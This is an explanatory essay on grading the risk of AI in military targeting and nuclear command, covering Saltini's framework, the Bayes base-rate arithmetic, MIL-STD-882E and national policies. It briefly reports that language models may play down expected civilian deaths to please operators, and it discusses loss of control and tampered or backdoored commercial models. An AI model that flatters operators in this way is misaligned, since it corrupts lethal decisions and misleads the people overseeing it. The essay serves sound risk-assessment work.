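# Assessing the risk of AI in military decision chains by where and how it is used

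## Military decision chains and where AI enters them

A military decision chain is the sequence of steps from sensing and communication, through analysis, warning and recommendation, to a decision and its execution. Armed forces have automated parts of these chains for decades. They now use AI, or are considering using it, at almost every step, for tasks such as picking the radio link for a message, translating an intercepted call, looking for vehicles in satellite pictures and ranking targets for a commander.

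An accuracy figure alone is a poor guide to risk, because risk depends on the severity of a harm as well as its likelihood. Severity varies greatly with where in the decision chain a program is used. Suppose two programs each make a mistake once in a hundred uses. One picks message routes, and a mistake delays a message by ten seconds. The other recommends targets, and a mistake puts the wrong building on the list. After a thousand uses, the routing program has caused less than two minutes of delay in total, while the targeting program has recommended about ten wrong buildings to an officer.

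### A conventional targeting chain

American doctrine has six steps for striking a target that turns up at short notice, such as a mobile missile launcher parked near a village. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the U.S. military's targeting manual, lists the inputs and outputs of each step.

In the find step, a drone camera or other sensor picks up an object, and intelligence staff compare it with what the commander asked them to look for. They may pass it on as a potential target, hand it to slower deliberate planning, keep looking, or drop it, perhaps adding it to the no-strike list. In the fix step, they turn more sensors on the object and pass on a positive identification, a precise location and an estimate of how long it will stay put. Sensor operators then track it. If they lose it, they will probably have to repeat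 the fix step, and perhaps the find step too.

Most of the judgement takes place in the target step. Operations staff check the launcher against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement and the no-strike list. They estimate the harm to civilians, match a weapon to the target and send a recommendation to whoever has the authority to approve it. In the engage step, an aircraft crew or missile battery must receive and understand the order, and they keep checking the target's identity until they fire. Analysts then assess the damage. After a confirmed miss, a commander may authorise a second attack.

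Under the manual, a decision to strike where civilians may die cannot rest on a mechanical or numerical process alone, and the most sensitive cases go up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. But an aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete all six steps of the chain by itself, with much less coordination and approval, so very few people are in a position to catch a wrong detection before it leads to a strike.

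### A nuclear warning chain

Only the President can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-72* (2020). The systems that warn the President of an attack, inform the decision and transmit the order are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

The U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides the warning process into four steps. In the surveillance step, satellites and radars around the world report missile launches and other events. Correlation combines those reports with intelligence. In the warning step, staff hold voice conferences with the sensor sites to check that the data are valid. In the assessment step, the commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, judges how likely it is that an attack on North America is in progress. That judgement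 goes over an emergency conference line to the President, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs.

There is little time to decide on and carry out a nuclear response. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) puts the warning time at 15 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental attack and only minutes for a submarine-launched or regional one. If the President orders a strike, the order passes through the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the combatant commanders and then to the forces, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication (AFDP) 3-72*. It travels as a short encrypted code called an emergency action message. Crews check the message against sealed authenticators, and two people must act to carry out the order. Bombers can turn back after take-off but, as Hays points out, nobody can disable a land-based missile once it is in the air.

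A warning system can fail by missing a real launch or by raising a false alarm, for instance when software mistakes an atmospheric effect for a rocket plume. Designers can usually reduce one type of error by accepting more of the other. A lower alert threshold means fewer missed launches but more false alarms, and a higher threshold has the opposite effect.

The traditional protection is redundancy, which means having more than one way to do or check a task. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) explains that an alert in the American system requires detection by at least two independent sensor systems. The sensors should also work on different physical principles. Infrared satellites detect heat and radars detect reflected radio waves, so a glint of sunlight that causes a false detection by the satellite should not affect the radar.

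### AI in the five functions of nuclear command

American doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions. The table below shortens the definitions in Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025). Saltini and colleagues, along with Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, discuss uses of AI across most of these functions.

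| Function | What it covers | Possible AI tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Assigning, training, deploying and maintaining forces and weapons | Predicting equipment failures, tracking readiness |
| Planning | Writing and changing plans for nuclear use | Generating and re-ranking strike options |
| Situation monitoring | Gathering, assessing and sharing information on forces, possible targets and world events | Sorting images, translating, combining sensor data, early warning |
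| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation on nuclear use | Summarising the situation, comparing options, recommending one |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to fire, stop, destroy or disable | Composing order messages, choosing their routes |

Large parts of NC3 are secret, so it is hard to establish how much of this already happens. Shanahan, a retired general who set up the Pentagon's first operational AI programme, saw no evidence in September 2025 that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into NC3. Mishra and Reiner, writing the same month, treat AI as a long-standing part of it. Much of this difference comes from how they use the term "AI", since Mishra and Reiner's examples include rule-based missile-detection software and Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 sensors. Saltini and colleagues go further and think it highly likely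 that cutting-edge AI is already on its way into NC3, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic work with American nuclear laboratories. That work is weak evidence, because trying out a model on research problems in a laboratory is very different from relying on one in a warning centre.

Shanahan worries more about AI influencing nuclear decisions indirectly. Most nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems also serve conventional forces, and intelligence from conventional systems shapes what nuclear commanders believe. An image classifier that nobody considers part of a nuclear system can still affect a nuclear decision, and the decision-makers may not know that AI was involved.

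### Three kinds of AI

Rule-based software follows instructions that people wrote, and the same input always gives the same output. Missile early-warning systems work this way. Mishra and Reiner describe rules that identify a launch and its trajectory from sensor data and send the result to human operators for validation. Such software fails in situations its programmers did not foresee, such as a research rocket that climbs like a missile. It fails the same way every time, which helps engineers find the faulty rule.

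Narrow machine learning programs learn patterns from examples. Engineers show a program thousands of pictures with and without tanks until it can tell them apart. It does that one job, often very well, and needs retraining for another. It is prone to error when conditions differ from its examples, such as when there is snow, new camouflage or an inflatable decoy. An enemy can create such differences on purpose or corrupt the training data beforehand. The program may give a wrong label a high confidence score, and its engineers may never learn why.

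Language models are general-purpose systems that learn from enormous quantities of text. One model can translate an intercept, summarise a hundred reports and draft a plan. Its writing is fluent even when it is wrong, so an invented detail reads just like a true one. It can also answer the same question differently the next time. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, add that a model may give operators the answers they want, for example by playing down expected civilian deaths. Researchers have seen this tendency in experiments, but how strong it is in military use is not known. Shanahan judged the language models of 2025 too brittle and opaque for intelligence analysis behind nuclear decisions. Models have improved a great deal since then, but there are still very few real nuclear decisions from wars and crises for them to learn from, which was his other point. When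 a language model works as an agent, it carries out a series of actions through other software, so its mistakes can include wrong actions as well as wrong text.

Real products mix these types. A decision support system is software that turns data into assessments, options or recommendations for a human decision-maker. It may use a classifier to find vehicles, rules to screen out protected sites and a language model to write the summary. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that one such product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, reportedly includes Anthropic's model Claude. They also note that the Pentagon has used decision support systems in operations, most recently in Iran.

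### A ladder of tasks

Six tasks cover most of these uses. They range roughly from tasks with many checks between an error and someone's death to tasks with almost none.

1. Choosing message routes. Software picks the satellite link, cable or radio band for each message and switches when an enemy jams one. After a bad choice the message arrives late or not at all, and the sender tries another path.
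2. Translating and summarising. A summary that drops the word "exercise" from an intercepted order turns a drill into a mobilisation. The analyst copies it into a report, other reports cite that one, and soon nobody remembers that a machine wrote the sentence.
3. Sorting images. A false alarm puts a bus on the list of possible launchers, and the fix step has to catch it. A miss is worse in one respect, because nobody goes back to check a picture that the software set aside.
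4. Early warning. A false alarm pulls commanders into an emergency conference and starts the clock on a decision. A miss uses up minutes that the President would have needed.
5. Generating options. An unworkable plan wastes the time of the staff who reject it, or sends aircraft out short of fuel if they don't. The system can also leave the best option off the list, and a commander cannot choose what is not there.
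6. Recommending a strike. If the recommendation is wrong, only the person who approves it and the crew who carry it out can still stop it.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe what the top of the ladder might look like. A system gives analysts a ranked list of targets, with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian harm for each. The chosen target is about to move, so an analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system offers one with a larger bomb and raises its estimate of the harm. The officer, the authorising commander and a military lawyer weigh the risk of losing the target against the added danger to civilians. If the system's estimate is wrong, all three are relying on the same wrong number, so their reviews don't work as three separate checks.

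The order is only rough, because risk depends on the decision chain a task belongs to as well as the task's place on the ladder. A routing failure that delays a presidential order to stop an attack does far more damage than a poor option in a training exercise.

### Judging the system and its users

Performance is how well a system does its task, measured by accuracy, speed or something else. In a series of experiments called DASH, the U.S. Air Force measured how well algorithms generate options. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that in the second experiment, algorithms wrote attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, though some of the plans would not have worked. The U.S. Department of War, a name the Defense Department has also used since September 2025, said that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 to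 more than 90 percent. According to the U.S. Air Force, the best systems in DASH 3 produced options in under a minute, and 97 percent were viable. Human planners took around 19 minutes, and 48 percent of their options were viable. This compares the best machines with typical people, which favors the machines, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

Faster planning also shifts work to the people who check the plans. If a program writes a hundred plans in the time a staff officer needs for one, and seventy are valid, someone has to catch the thirty that aren't. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted the DASH 3 result with other recent Air Force tests in which planning algorithms made subtle errors, and a hurried reviewer is likely to miss such errors.

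Reliability is how consistently a system gives correct output under the conditions of its use, including enemy interference. An image classifier that finds 95 of 100 trucks on a clear test range but only 60 in fog is unreliable in the field. The United States requires nuclear systems to be certified, through a formal process to make sure that equipment does exactly what its designers intended, even under attack. Hays notes that some newer sensor networks that may feed NC3 are not certified, and asks how much weight their data should get.

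Transparency is the extent to which people can find out why a system gave a particular output. An officer who questions a rule-based missile alert can look up which threshold the signal crossed, but may find only a score behind a neural network's label.

Most governments respond to doubts on these points by keeping a human in the loop, so that a person must approve an action before it happens. General Anthony Cotton, then head of U.S. Strategic Command, promised this in 2025 for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. In a conventional strike, the commander approves the target. How well this arrangement works depends on how much attention that person can give. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, as when an analyst with four minutes left approves the top entry on a ranked list because the last twenty were right. Shanahan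 is just as wary of the opposite error, in which an officer trusts his gut and dismisses a machine's correct output.

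## Analyses that separate the model from its use

A targeting program is far more dangerous than a routing program that makes mistakes equally often, because of where it is used. Alice Saltini, a researcher on AI and nuclear weapons, has tried to turn this observation into a method by separating technological risk, which comes from the model itself, from integration risk, which comes from where and how people use the model. Other researchers divide the problem differently, and some worry that judging AI by its use allows unsafe technology to be used.

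### Saltini's framework

In 2023 the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, ran workshops with experts from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, drew on these workshops to argue that the same defect matters more in some tasks than in others. The opacity of a deep-learning model matters little when the model picks communication paths, because operators mostly need to know whether the message arrived. A leader who receives a model's advice on a nuclear response has a much greater need to know the reasons behind it.

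Saltini sorted uses in NC3 into four levels of impact.

| Impact | Her examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Monitoring system health, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, spotting launch preparations, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

Integration risk also depends on autonomy, which in her scheme runs from automating a single task to acting with no human intervention. On the technological side, she listed transparency, reliability, performance, generalisability (how well a model copes with different tasks) and scalability (how much it improves with more data and computing power). Under reliability she included hallucination (a model's tendency to produce false output with confidence), vulnerability to cyberattack, and misalignment (behaviour that departs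 from what people want).

The impact levels are hard to apply to a program without knowing how it is used. A program that scans satellite pictures analyses sensor data, which puts it in the moderate level. If the pictures show missile garages, the same program is spotting launch preparations, which puts it in the high level. An assessor can't choose between the two without knowing who receives the output and what they do with it.

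The technological side has a similar problem. Saltini counted performance and scalability as sources of risk, and expected reliability risks to grow as models advance. A better model usually makes fewer mistakes at a given task, but people then change how they use it, trusting it with more important tasks where each remaining mistake does more harm.

Saltini proposed that the five states stop putting cutting-edge deep-learning models, especially language models, into the parts of NC3 with the highest integration risk. This moratorium would last until the models became fully interpretable and developers had solved their other technological risks. Whether it covered a system would depend on both the model and its use, so a language model could still help with training. She suggested that governments develop her lists into a scoring system but supplied no scores or weights, so two assessors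 could agree on every attribute of a system and still disagree about whether the moratorium covers it.

A year later, in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) cut the technological attributes to three: reliability, transparency and performance. Integration risk ranged from low-stakes tasks, such as making communication more efficient, to high-stakes ones, such as formulating strike recommendations. They also included the system's design and built-in redundancy in the assessment.

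The approach comes from civil nuclear power, where American regulators have moved from prescribing safety equipment towards requiring measurable results. In the regulator's example of a skydiver, a performance-based rule requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet but doesn't specify whether to use a ripcord or an automatic device. For nuclear command, the equivalent would be a limit on the yearly probability of an accidental launch.

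The article uses "performance" in two senses. In its list of technological risks, performance is a quality of the model, separate from reliability. In its call for performance-based rules, performance includes reliability, accurate and well-aligned output, and the effectiveness of the guardrails around the AI. A high test score is evidence about performance only in the first, narrower sense. A mediocre missile detector can be part of a warning system that performs well because radar crews reject its false alarms, while an excellent detector can make the system worse if the crews stop checking.

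In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, Saltini (2025) uses three variables: the model's attributes, the scope of its role in or near NC3, and the level of human control and redundancy. Autonomy was part of integration risk in 2023, but human control is now in a separate variable. This is an improvement because a government can often add a check without changing the model or its task. In Saltini's example, an opaque vision model in an early-warning system creates high risk if there is no verification or redundancy. The same model could be beneficial if engineers can largely fix its hallucinations and its weakness to cyberattack, and other systems do the same job alongside it.

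Her test for acceptable use in the 2025 brief is that an AI failure should never have catastrophic consequences. No engineer can guarantee this for a real system, so the 2024 limit on probability is easier to apply.

Saltini also calls the risks and benefits heavily interconnected. For example, an assessor can't judge whether hallucination is good or bad without knowing what the model is used for. A model in a warning centre that reports a nonexistent missile could start a war. In a war game, she suggests, the same tendency could be useful, because it confronts officers with situations they had not foreseen.

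### Other ways to divide the problem

Hruby and Miller (2021), in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, ranked nuclear uses of AI for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. They plotted each use by benefit and risk, and coloured it by its likely effect on strategic stability, roughly how far it would calm or worsen a nuclear rivalry. They rated reliable communication highest in benefit and lowest in risk. They rated automated retaliatory launch the riskiest use in nuclear command, control and communications, and the most destabilising.

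This scheme has the advantage of counting AI's benefits as well as its possible errors, because leaving AI out has risks too. Hruby and Miller argue that if an attack cuts communication lines, leaders may be under less pressure to escalate if software can reroute messages at once.

Hruby and Miller also called AI for decision support "relatively low risk", while Saltini put suggesting courses of action in a crisis at her second-highest level. The rankings differ partly because Hruby and Miller grouped response options with situational awareness, a less risky task, and wrote before language models became the main candidates for the work. Both rankings rest on expert judgement, and neither includes measurements that could show which is right.

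Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025), in *AI and Human Oversight*, go further than Saltini. They argue that risk arises only when someone uses an AI system for a particular decision, and is not a property of the system itself. They rate each use on a grid of "system influence", the weight the AI's output carries next to other evidence, and "decision consequence", the harm a wrong decision could do. They adapted the grid from a 2018 engineering standard for computer models of medical devices, and their examples are civilian. A loan-approval model has high influence and high consequence, so a loan officer should keep full authority over the decision. Software that books hospital appointments has medium influence and low consequence, so staff only need to monitor it.

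Influence is a useful idea for military systems. A satellite detector has less influence when a radar must confirm its alerts than when those alerts are the only evidence. Its influence can also grow without anyone deciding that it should, as busy analysts stop looking at the other evidence. The grid's weakness is that it doesn't rate the quality of the model separately. It includes the probability of an error in decision consequence, and the loan example gives no error rate. Two loan models would get the same rating even if one were wrong twice as often.

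*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) addresses the danger that people become unable to direct or stop an AI system. Stix and colleagues would ideally assess the model's capabilities, but researchers do not agree on which capabilities could lead to a loss of control, or at what level. So they start from the deployment context, which they define as the use case together with the environment. An AI that transliterates old documents for an army and one that works in a targeting system both operate in a military environment, but only the second is in a high-stakes context.

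Stix and colleagues next look at the system's affordances (what it can reach) and its permissions (what it may do there). A headquarters could let a planning model read a unit's messages but not send any. Officials can set such limits now, before researchers agree on how dangerous the model's abilities are. Stix and colleagues also reject a few uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits and safeguards. They accept that tight limits make a system less useful, and expect economic and strategic pressure to loosen them.

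A framework from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, covers decision support systems under the headings of scope, data and human-machine interaction. Many of its questions concern how well a model fits a task. One is whether the setting resembles the model's training data. Another is whether a forecast depends on physical laws, like the path of a missile, or on human choices, like what an enemy general will do next. There are no accurate models of human choices, so an officer might reasonably trust a system's missile tracks and ignore its guesses about the general.

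CSET recommends that commanders decide when, where and in what context their staff may use a system, and prepare their forces to adjust its settings as conditions and risk tolerance change. It also recommends that units using these systems certify regularly. Under this arrangement, a unit that got good results with the software in one campaign would still need permission to use it in the next.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* proposes a common US method for assessing the risk of AI in NC3 and stockpile stewardship, the work of keeping warheads safe and usable. It treats modelling how warheads age as a lower operational risk than early warning or decision support. But an insecure model could leak technical data about nuclear weapons even if all its answers were correct. A scheme that grades uses only by the harm from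 wrong outputs would therefore underrate the risk of warhead modelling.

The memo's proposed assessment would cover false output, over-reliance by users and information security. The memo recommends testing AI with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, and staging attacks on the system and its users together. Of these schemes, the memo's comes closest to a list of experiments someone could run.

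### The same detector in two places

Stix and colleagues say that a malfunction in a high-stakes context is more likely to have severe consequences, but not necessarily more likely to occur. Even if the software is no more likely to malfunction in such a context, the reliability of its alerts can change completely.

Suppose a detector looks for mobile missile launchers in satellite pictures. It flags 99 percent of launchers (its sensitivity) and 1 percent of other objects (its false-alarm rate). The table shows its results for 100,000 objects in a region where launchers are rare and 100,000 in a region where half the objects are launchers.

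| | Launchers rare | Launchers common |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers present | 100 | 50,000 |
| Launchers flagged | 99 | 49,500 |
| Launchers missed | 1 | 500 |
| Other objects flagged | 999 | 500 |
| Total alerts | 1,098 | 50,000 |
| Share of alerts that are right | about 9% | 99% |

In the first region, more than nine out of ten alerts are wrong, although the detector works exactly as its engineers promised. There are so many other objects that 1 percent of them far outnumber the launchers. The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. If s is the sensitivity, f the false-alarm rate and p the share of objects that are launchers (the base rate), then:

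share of alerts that are right = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

For 99 percent of alerts in the first region to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 percent to about 0.001 percent. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need more than 91 hours to check all 1,098. A second detector with the same error rates could recheck the alerts. About 91 percent of those it confirmed would be right, and roughly one more launcher would be missed, but these estimates hold only if the two detectors make their mistakes independently.

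The base rate, p, depends on where the model is used and not on the model itself, so this part of the argument is compatible with Saltini's distinction. The model determines s and f, while the deployment determines p and the harm each error causes. An assessor can keep these inputs separate and combine them in a calculation, but adding a grade for the model to a grade for its use does not work.

Suppose a second, more cautious detector has a sensitivity of 90 percent and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent. In the region with few launchers, it misses ten launchers instead of one but raises about 100 false alarms instead of 999. The first detector is better there only if a miss does more than about 100 times as much harm as a false alarm. If an alert only asks an analyst to look again, a false alarm takes a few minutes of the analyst's time, and the first detector is probably better. If an alert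 goes almost straight into a strike recommendation, a false alarm can lead to the bombing of a bus, and the second detector may be safer. In the region full of launchers, the first detector is better even if a miss does only a fifth as much harm as a false alarm. So neither detector has the lower technological risk in general.

In real deployments, fog, camouflage and decoys can also change s and f. CSET makes this point about settings that differ from the training data. Reliability depends partly on the model and partly on where it is used, so a test in one region gives a figure for that region. Technological and integration risk are best understood as two sets of questions about one system, rather than as two quantities that separate teams could measure.

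### Excluding models or grading uses

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) fear that assessments will be adjusted to suit the technology. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. They argue that a society must decide through democratic deliberation how much harm it will tolerate, and that engineers must then show that a system stays within that limit. They take this division of labour from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. They accuse AI companies of setting their own limits and of using a supposed arms race with China to justify looser ones.

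Khlaaf and Myers West propose holding military AI, including general-purpose models, to the thresholds that other safety-critical technology must already meet. One existing scale, the safety integrity level, limits how often a safety function may fail when it is needed. Level 1 allows failure in 1 to 10 percent of cases, and level 4 in only 0.001 to 0.01 percent. If a miss counts as a failure, the 99 percent detector is on the border between levels 1 and 2, the two weakest. Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as a yardstick, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways than people do. The detector's makers therefore could not defend it by showing that human analysts miss more launchers.

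Khlaaf and Myers West argue for constraining the technology itself, but their position is partly compatible with grading risk by use. They too hold that nobody can judge the safety of an AI system in the abstract, and that tests must address a specific use or a range of thresholds. They object to using general benchmarks, such as puzzle-solving scores, as evidence that a model is fit for command and control. Saltini could agree with all of this, but disagrees with them about who sets the threshold and whether military urgency may lower it.

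Their best argument for model-level rules concerns security. Commercial models may contain tampered data or hidden weaknesses from their supply chain, and commercial and military versions are poorly separated. Such a weakness is present in every system that uses the model. If a command approves a model for message routing because that use is low-impact, it could give an attacker a way into the network that also carries warnings and orders. Grading each use separately would miss this unless the assessor also traced which systems share a model and what each one connects to.

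In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that "AI" covers too many things to be a sensible target for criticism or regulation, and that objections to one system do not always apply to another. Two of their examples are intelligence tools. Palantir's MetaConstellation combines data from satellites, radars and text, and answers questions in plain language. Clearview AI's software matches faces against billions of pictures collected from the internet. Doubts about the legality of collecting those pictures do not apply to a missile detector, and the concern that a system could invent a sentence in a summary does not apply to a face matcher. Other objections apply to both tools, such as the concern that an analyst can trust them too much.

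This is a problem for anyone who grades by use alone, because both tools help with the same broad task but fail in different ways. It is equally a problem for a ban on a broad class such as "frontier AI". Wood and colleagues say that one can rarely tell from a system alone whether its use is permissible, and that context usually matters far more, but they set context aside to build their catalogue. An assessor would need both that catalogue and an account of the use.

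The case for excluding some models is strongest where nobody can estimate how often they fail. If a model is opaque and has no track record on the task, any estimate of its error rate is a guess, and so is any risk figure calculated from it. Keeping such a model out of the most dangerous roles is a reasonable precaution, and Saltini's moratorium follows roughly this logic.

By 2024, Saltini and Pan doubted that excluding types of frontier model achieves much. A list of forbidden types goes out of date as the technology changes, and other countries would find compliance very hard to verify. Such a list also does not guarantee a low risk of accidental launch, because old rule-based software can raise a false alarm even in a warning centre that uses no language models. They think that such bans create a false sense of security, as do promises to keep a human in the loop. Their method still allows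 a government to remove an AI system from a particular role if the calculated risk is too high, and they note that nuclear regulators keep some fixed rules where nobody can define a measurable result.

The condition for ending the 2023 moratorium is also a problem. Models must become entirely interpretable, but Saltini herself reported in 2025 that no technique could make large models interpretable without some loss of performance. The moratorium could therefore last indefinitely, even for a model with an excellent record. The model's failure rate in its intended role would be a fairer condition, if someone could measure it.

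Analysts agree more about excluding certain uses. Hruby and Miller want states to avoid automated retaliatory launch, Stix and colleagues reject direct AI control of nuclear weapons, and autonomous retaliation is alone at the top of Saltini's scale. A rule against these uses does not require defining a frontier model, and it still applies when a new kind of model appears. It does little to address harder, intermediate cases, such as a system that drafts options for a commander who has ten minutes to choose.

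### Where the numbers are missing

Careful definitions can expose a confusion, such as the one over "performance", and show which quantities an assessor needs, but they cannot supply the values. For the launcher detector, the assessor needs the error rates in the field, the share of objects that are launchers, the harm from each kind of mistake and the proportion of false alerts that analysts catch. A change in any of these can reverse the choice between two models, so a ranking made without them is provisional.

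Some of these numbers will be very hard to get. Saltini and Pan concede that nuclear safety methods deal poorly with human and organisational factors, and that countries may find they cannot confidently quantify the risk at all. The workshops behind the 2023 report included tabletop exercises, which hinted at how people treat AI advice but produced no error rates. Early warning poses an even more basic problem, because no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack. Engineers therefore have to test early-warning systems partly with simulated data, which Hruby and Miller warn must be constructed carefully to be complete and accurate.

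The Federation of American Scientists wants evaluators to test models on data relevant to the deployment, which for nuclear command could include highly sensitive military information. If that data were kept secret, outside researchers could examine a government's assessment method but could not verify the error rates it reports.

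## Official rules that grade AI by its use

Military engineers were grading software by its use long before language models existed. Weapons programmes use *MIL-STD-882E*, the US Department of Defense's 2012 system-safety standard, to decide how thoroughly to examine software before it goes into a missile, vehicle or aircraft. The standard offers a practical way to combine technological and integration risk. How the software will be used determines how much work engineers must do to examine it, and they learn from that work how good it is.

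### How the American safety standard works

For hardware such as a pump, engineers combine the severity of an accident with its probability, which they can estimate by running a few hundred pumps until some break. This doesn't work well for software, because every copy of a program has the same fault, which appears only when a particular input arrives. LDRA, which sells software-testing tools, explains that the standard therefore uses the software's degree of control over the hardware instead of its failure rate.

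Accidents fall into four severity categories. An accident is catastrophic if it could cause a death, a permanent total disability or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could cause a permanent partial disability, put three people in hospital or cause a loss of at least $1 million. It is marginal if it could make someone miss a day of work or cause a loss of at least $100,000, and negligible if it could cause only less harm than that. There are also thresholds for environmental damage.

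The highest category on the scale, catastrophic, begins at a single death, so the standard cannot rank software that could help start a nuclear war above software that could kill one mechanic.

The other input is the software control category. A tutorial published by NDIA, an American defence-industry association, defines it as a measure of a software function's autonomy, authority and redundancy. The five categories are:

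1. Autonomous. The software controls dangerous hardware, and nobody can step in to prevent an accident.
2. Semi-autonomous. The software controls dangerous hardware, but an independent safety mechanism has time to step in. This category also includes a display that requires an operator to take a set action immediately.
3. Redundant fault tolerant. The software issues a command that a person or another system must complete, or it supplies information for a critical decision. Independent back-ups protect against each hazard.
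4. Influential. The software supplies safety-related information, but the operator does not have to act on it to avoid an accident.
5. No safety impact. The software neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information.

Engineers look up the severity and the control category in a matrix, which gives a criticality index from 1 (most critical) to 5.

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
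|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4. Influential | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the minimum work. If a programme leaves some of that work undone, it must record a risk, and a sufficiently senior official must accept that risk.

| Index | Required work | Risk if the work is incomplete | Who can accept the risk |
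|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code, plus in-depth safety testing | High | The service's acquisition executive |
| 2 | Analysis of requirements, architecture and design, plus in-depth safety testing | Serious | Program executive officer |
| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture, plus in-depth safety testing | Medium | Program manager |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low | Program manager |
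| 5 | No safety-specific work | None | Nobody needs to |

Revision E still seems to be the current edition. Document Center's catalogue entry *MIL-STD-882 › System Safety* listed it as current in 2025, with one amendment. NDIA slides published in 2024 describe a working group that had found 62 gaps in the standard, and a plan for the Air Force to write revision F and then G. But a safety supplement from the Department of the Air Force (May 2026) still cited revision E.

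### One classifier in three uses

Suppose an air base buys an image classifier to file photographs of aircraft parts. If it puts a picture of a wing in the landing-gear folder, a clerk loses a minute finding it, so the software is in category 5 and needs no safety-specific testing. If mechanics then start using the classifier to decide which wings to inspect for cracks, the severity becomes catastrophic, because a missed crack could bring down an aircraft. The index is 3 if the classifier only influences the mechanics' decisions. If they stop looking at the wings it doesn't flag, it has more control than "influential" implies, and the index should be 2 or 1.

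In its second use, the same classifier flags possible missile launchers in satellite pictures. An analyst checks every flagged object against radar images before anyone treats it as a target. A mistake could still kill civilians, so the severity is catastrophic. Because these checks are independent, the software is in category 3 and the index is 2.

According to slides from NDIA, category 3 requires redundant, independent mechanisms for each hazardous condition. The analyst's check protects against false alarms but not against misses. If a missed launcher could go on to kill friendly troops, the engineers can put that hazard in category 3 only if they add a second check that catches misses, such as a radar search of the whole area.

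In the third use, the classifier marks an approaching object on a ship's air-defence display, and the crew must fire within seconds. The display requires immediate action, so the software is in category 2. Its index is 1, so engineers must examine everything down to the code. If the ship fired without the crew and no one could intervene, the software would move to category 1, but the index would still be 1 because the matrix gives both categories the same index for deadly hazards.

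None of these grades depends on the classifier's error rate, because the engineers measure it afterwards. This avoids adding a grade for the model to a grade for its use. It also means that an index of 1 means the software needs scrutiny, and software that has passed all its tests has the same index as software that nobody has tested.

The standard suits machine learning less well than older software. Reading a conventional program's code can reveal a fault. A neural network's code is mostly routine arithmetic, and its behaviour depends on millions of numbers learned from examples. An engineer could read every line without discovering that the network mistakes buses for launchers in snow. The code analysis that separates index 1 from index 2 therefore adds little for a classifier, and the assessment depends almost entirely on the tests.

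### Other ways to sort uses

In October 2024, the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) with a framework that classified specific uses of AI. The framework prohibited a few uses, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights and removing the human from actions critical to the President's decisions on nuclear weapons. Some prohibitions were conditional. Agencies could use AI to estimate civilian casualties only after rigorous testing and if trained people took responsibility for the estimates before a strike.

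A high-impact category, below the prohibitions, covered AI whose output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to national security, rights or safety. Agencies had to assess the risks of such a system, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and monitor it in use. An agency's chief AI officer could waive these requirements.

The launcher classifier would probably have counted as high-impact if analysts relied mainly on its flags. If they gave the radar images equal weight, an agency could have argued that it was not high-impact. This test of reliance resembles the "influence" that Kandikatla and Radeljić grade.

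Breaking Defense reported in 2024 that the framework placed no significant new restrictions on autonomous weapons and largely left them to an existing Pentagon directive.

Britain's approach focuses more on who is responsible. Under the Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936* (2024), a directive on dependable AI, teams assess the ethical risks of each AI project, and riskier projects need more senior approval. Each major part of the ministry has a Responsible AI Senior Officer who is accountable for how that part applies the rules. Assessing each project individually lets officials deal with uses that nobody thought to list, but two teams could grade similar projects differently.

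Ravi Panwar, a retired Indian general, has proposed five risk levels for military AI, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. He treats weapons and decision support separately, because a weapon can cause harm directly while decision support does so through the person it advises. His levels are a proposal to governments, so they give no official the power to approve anything.

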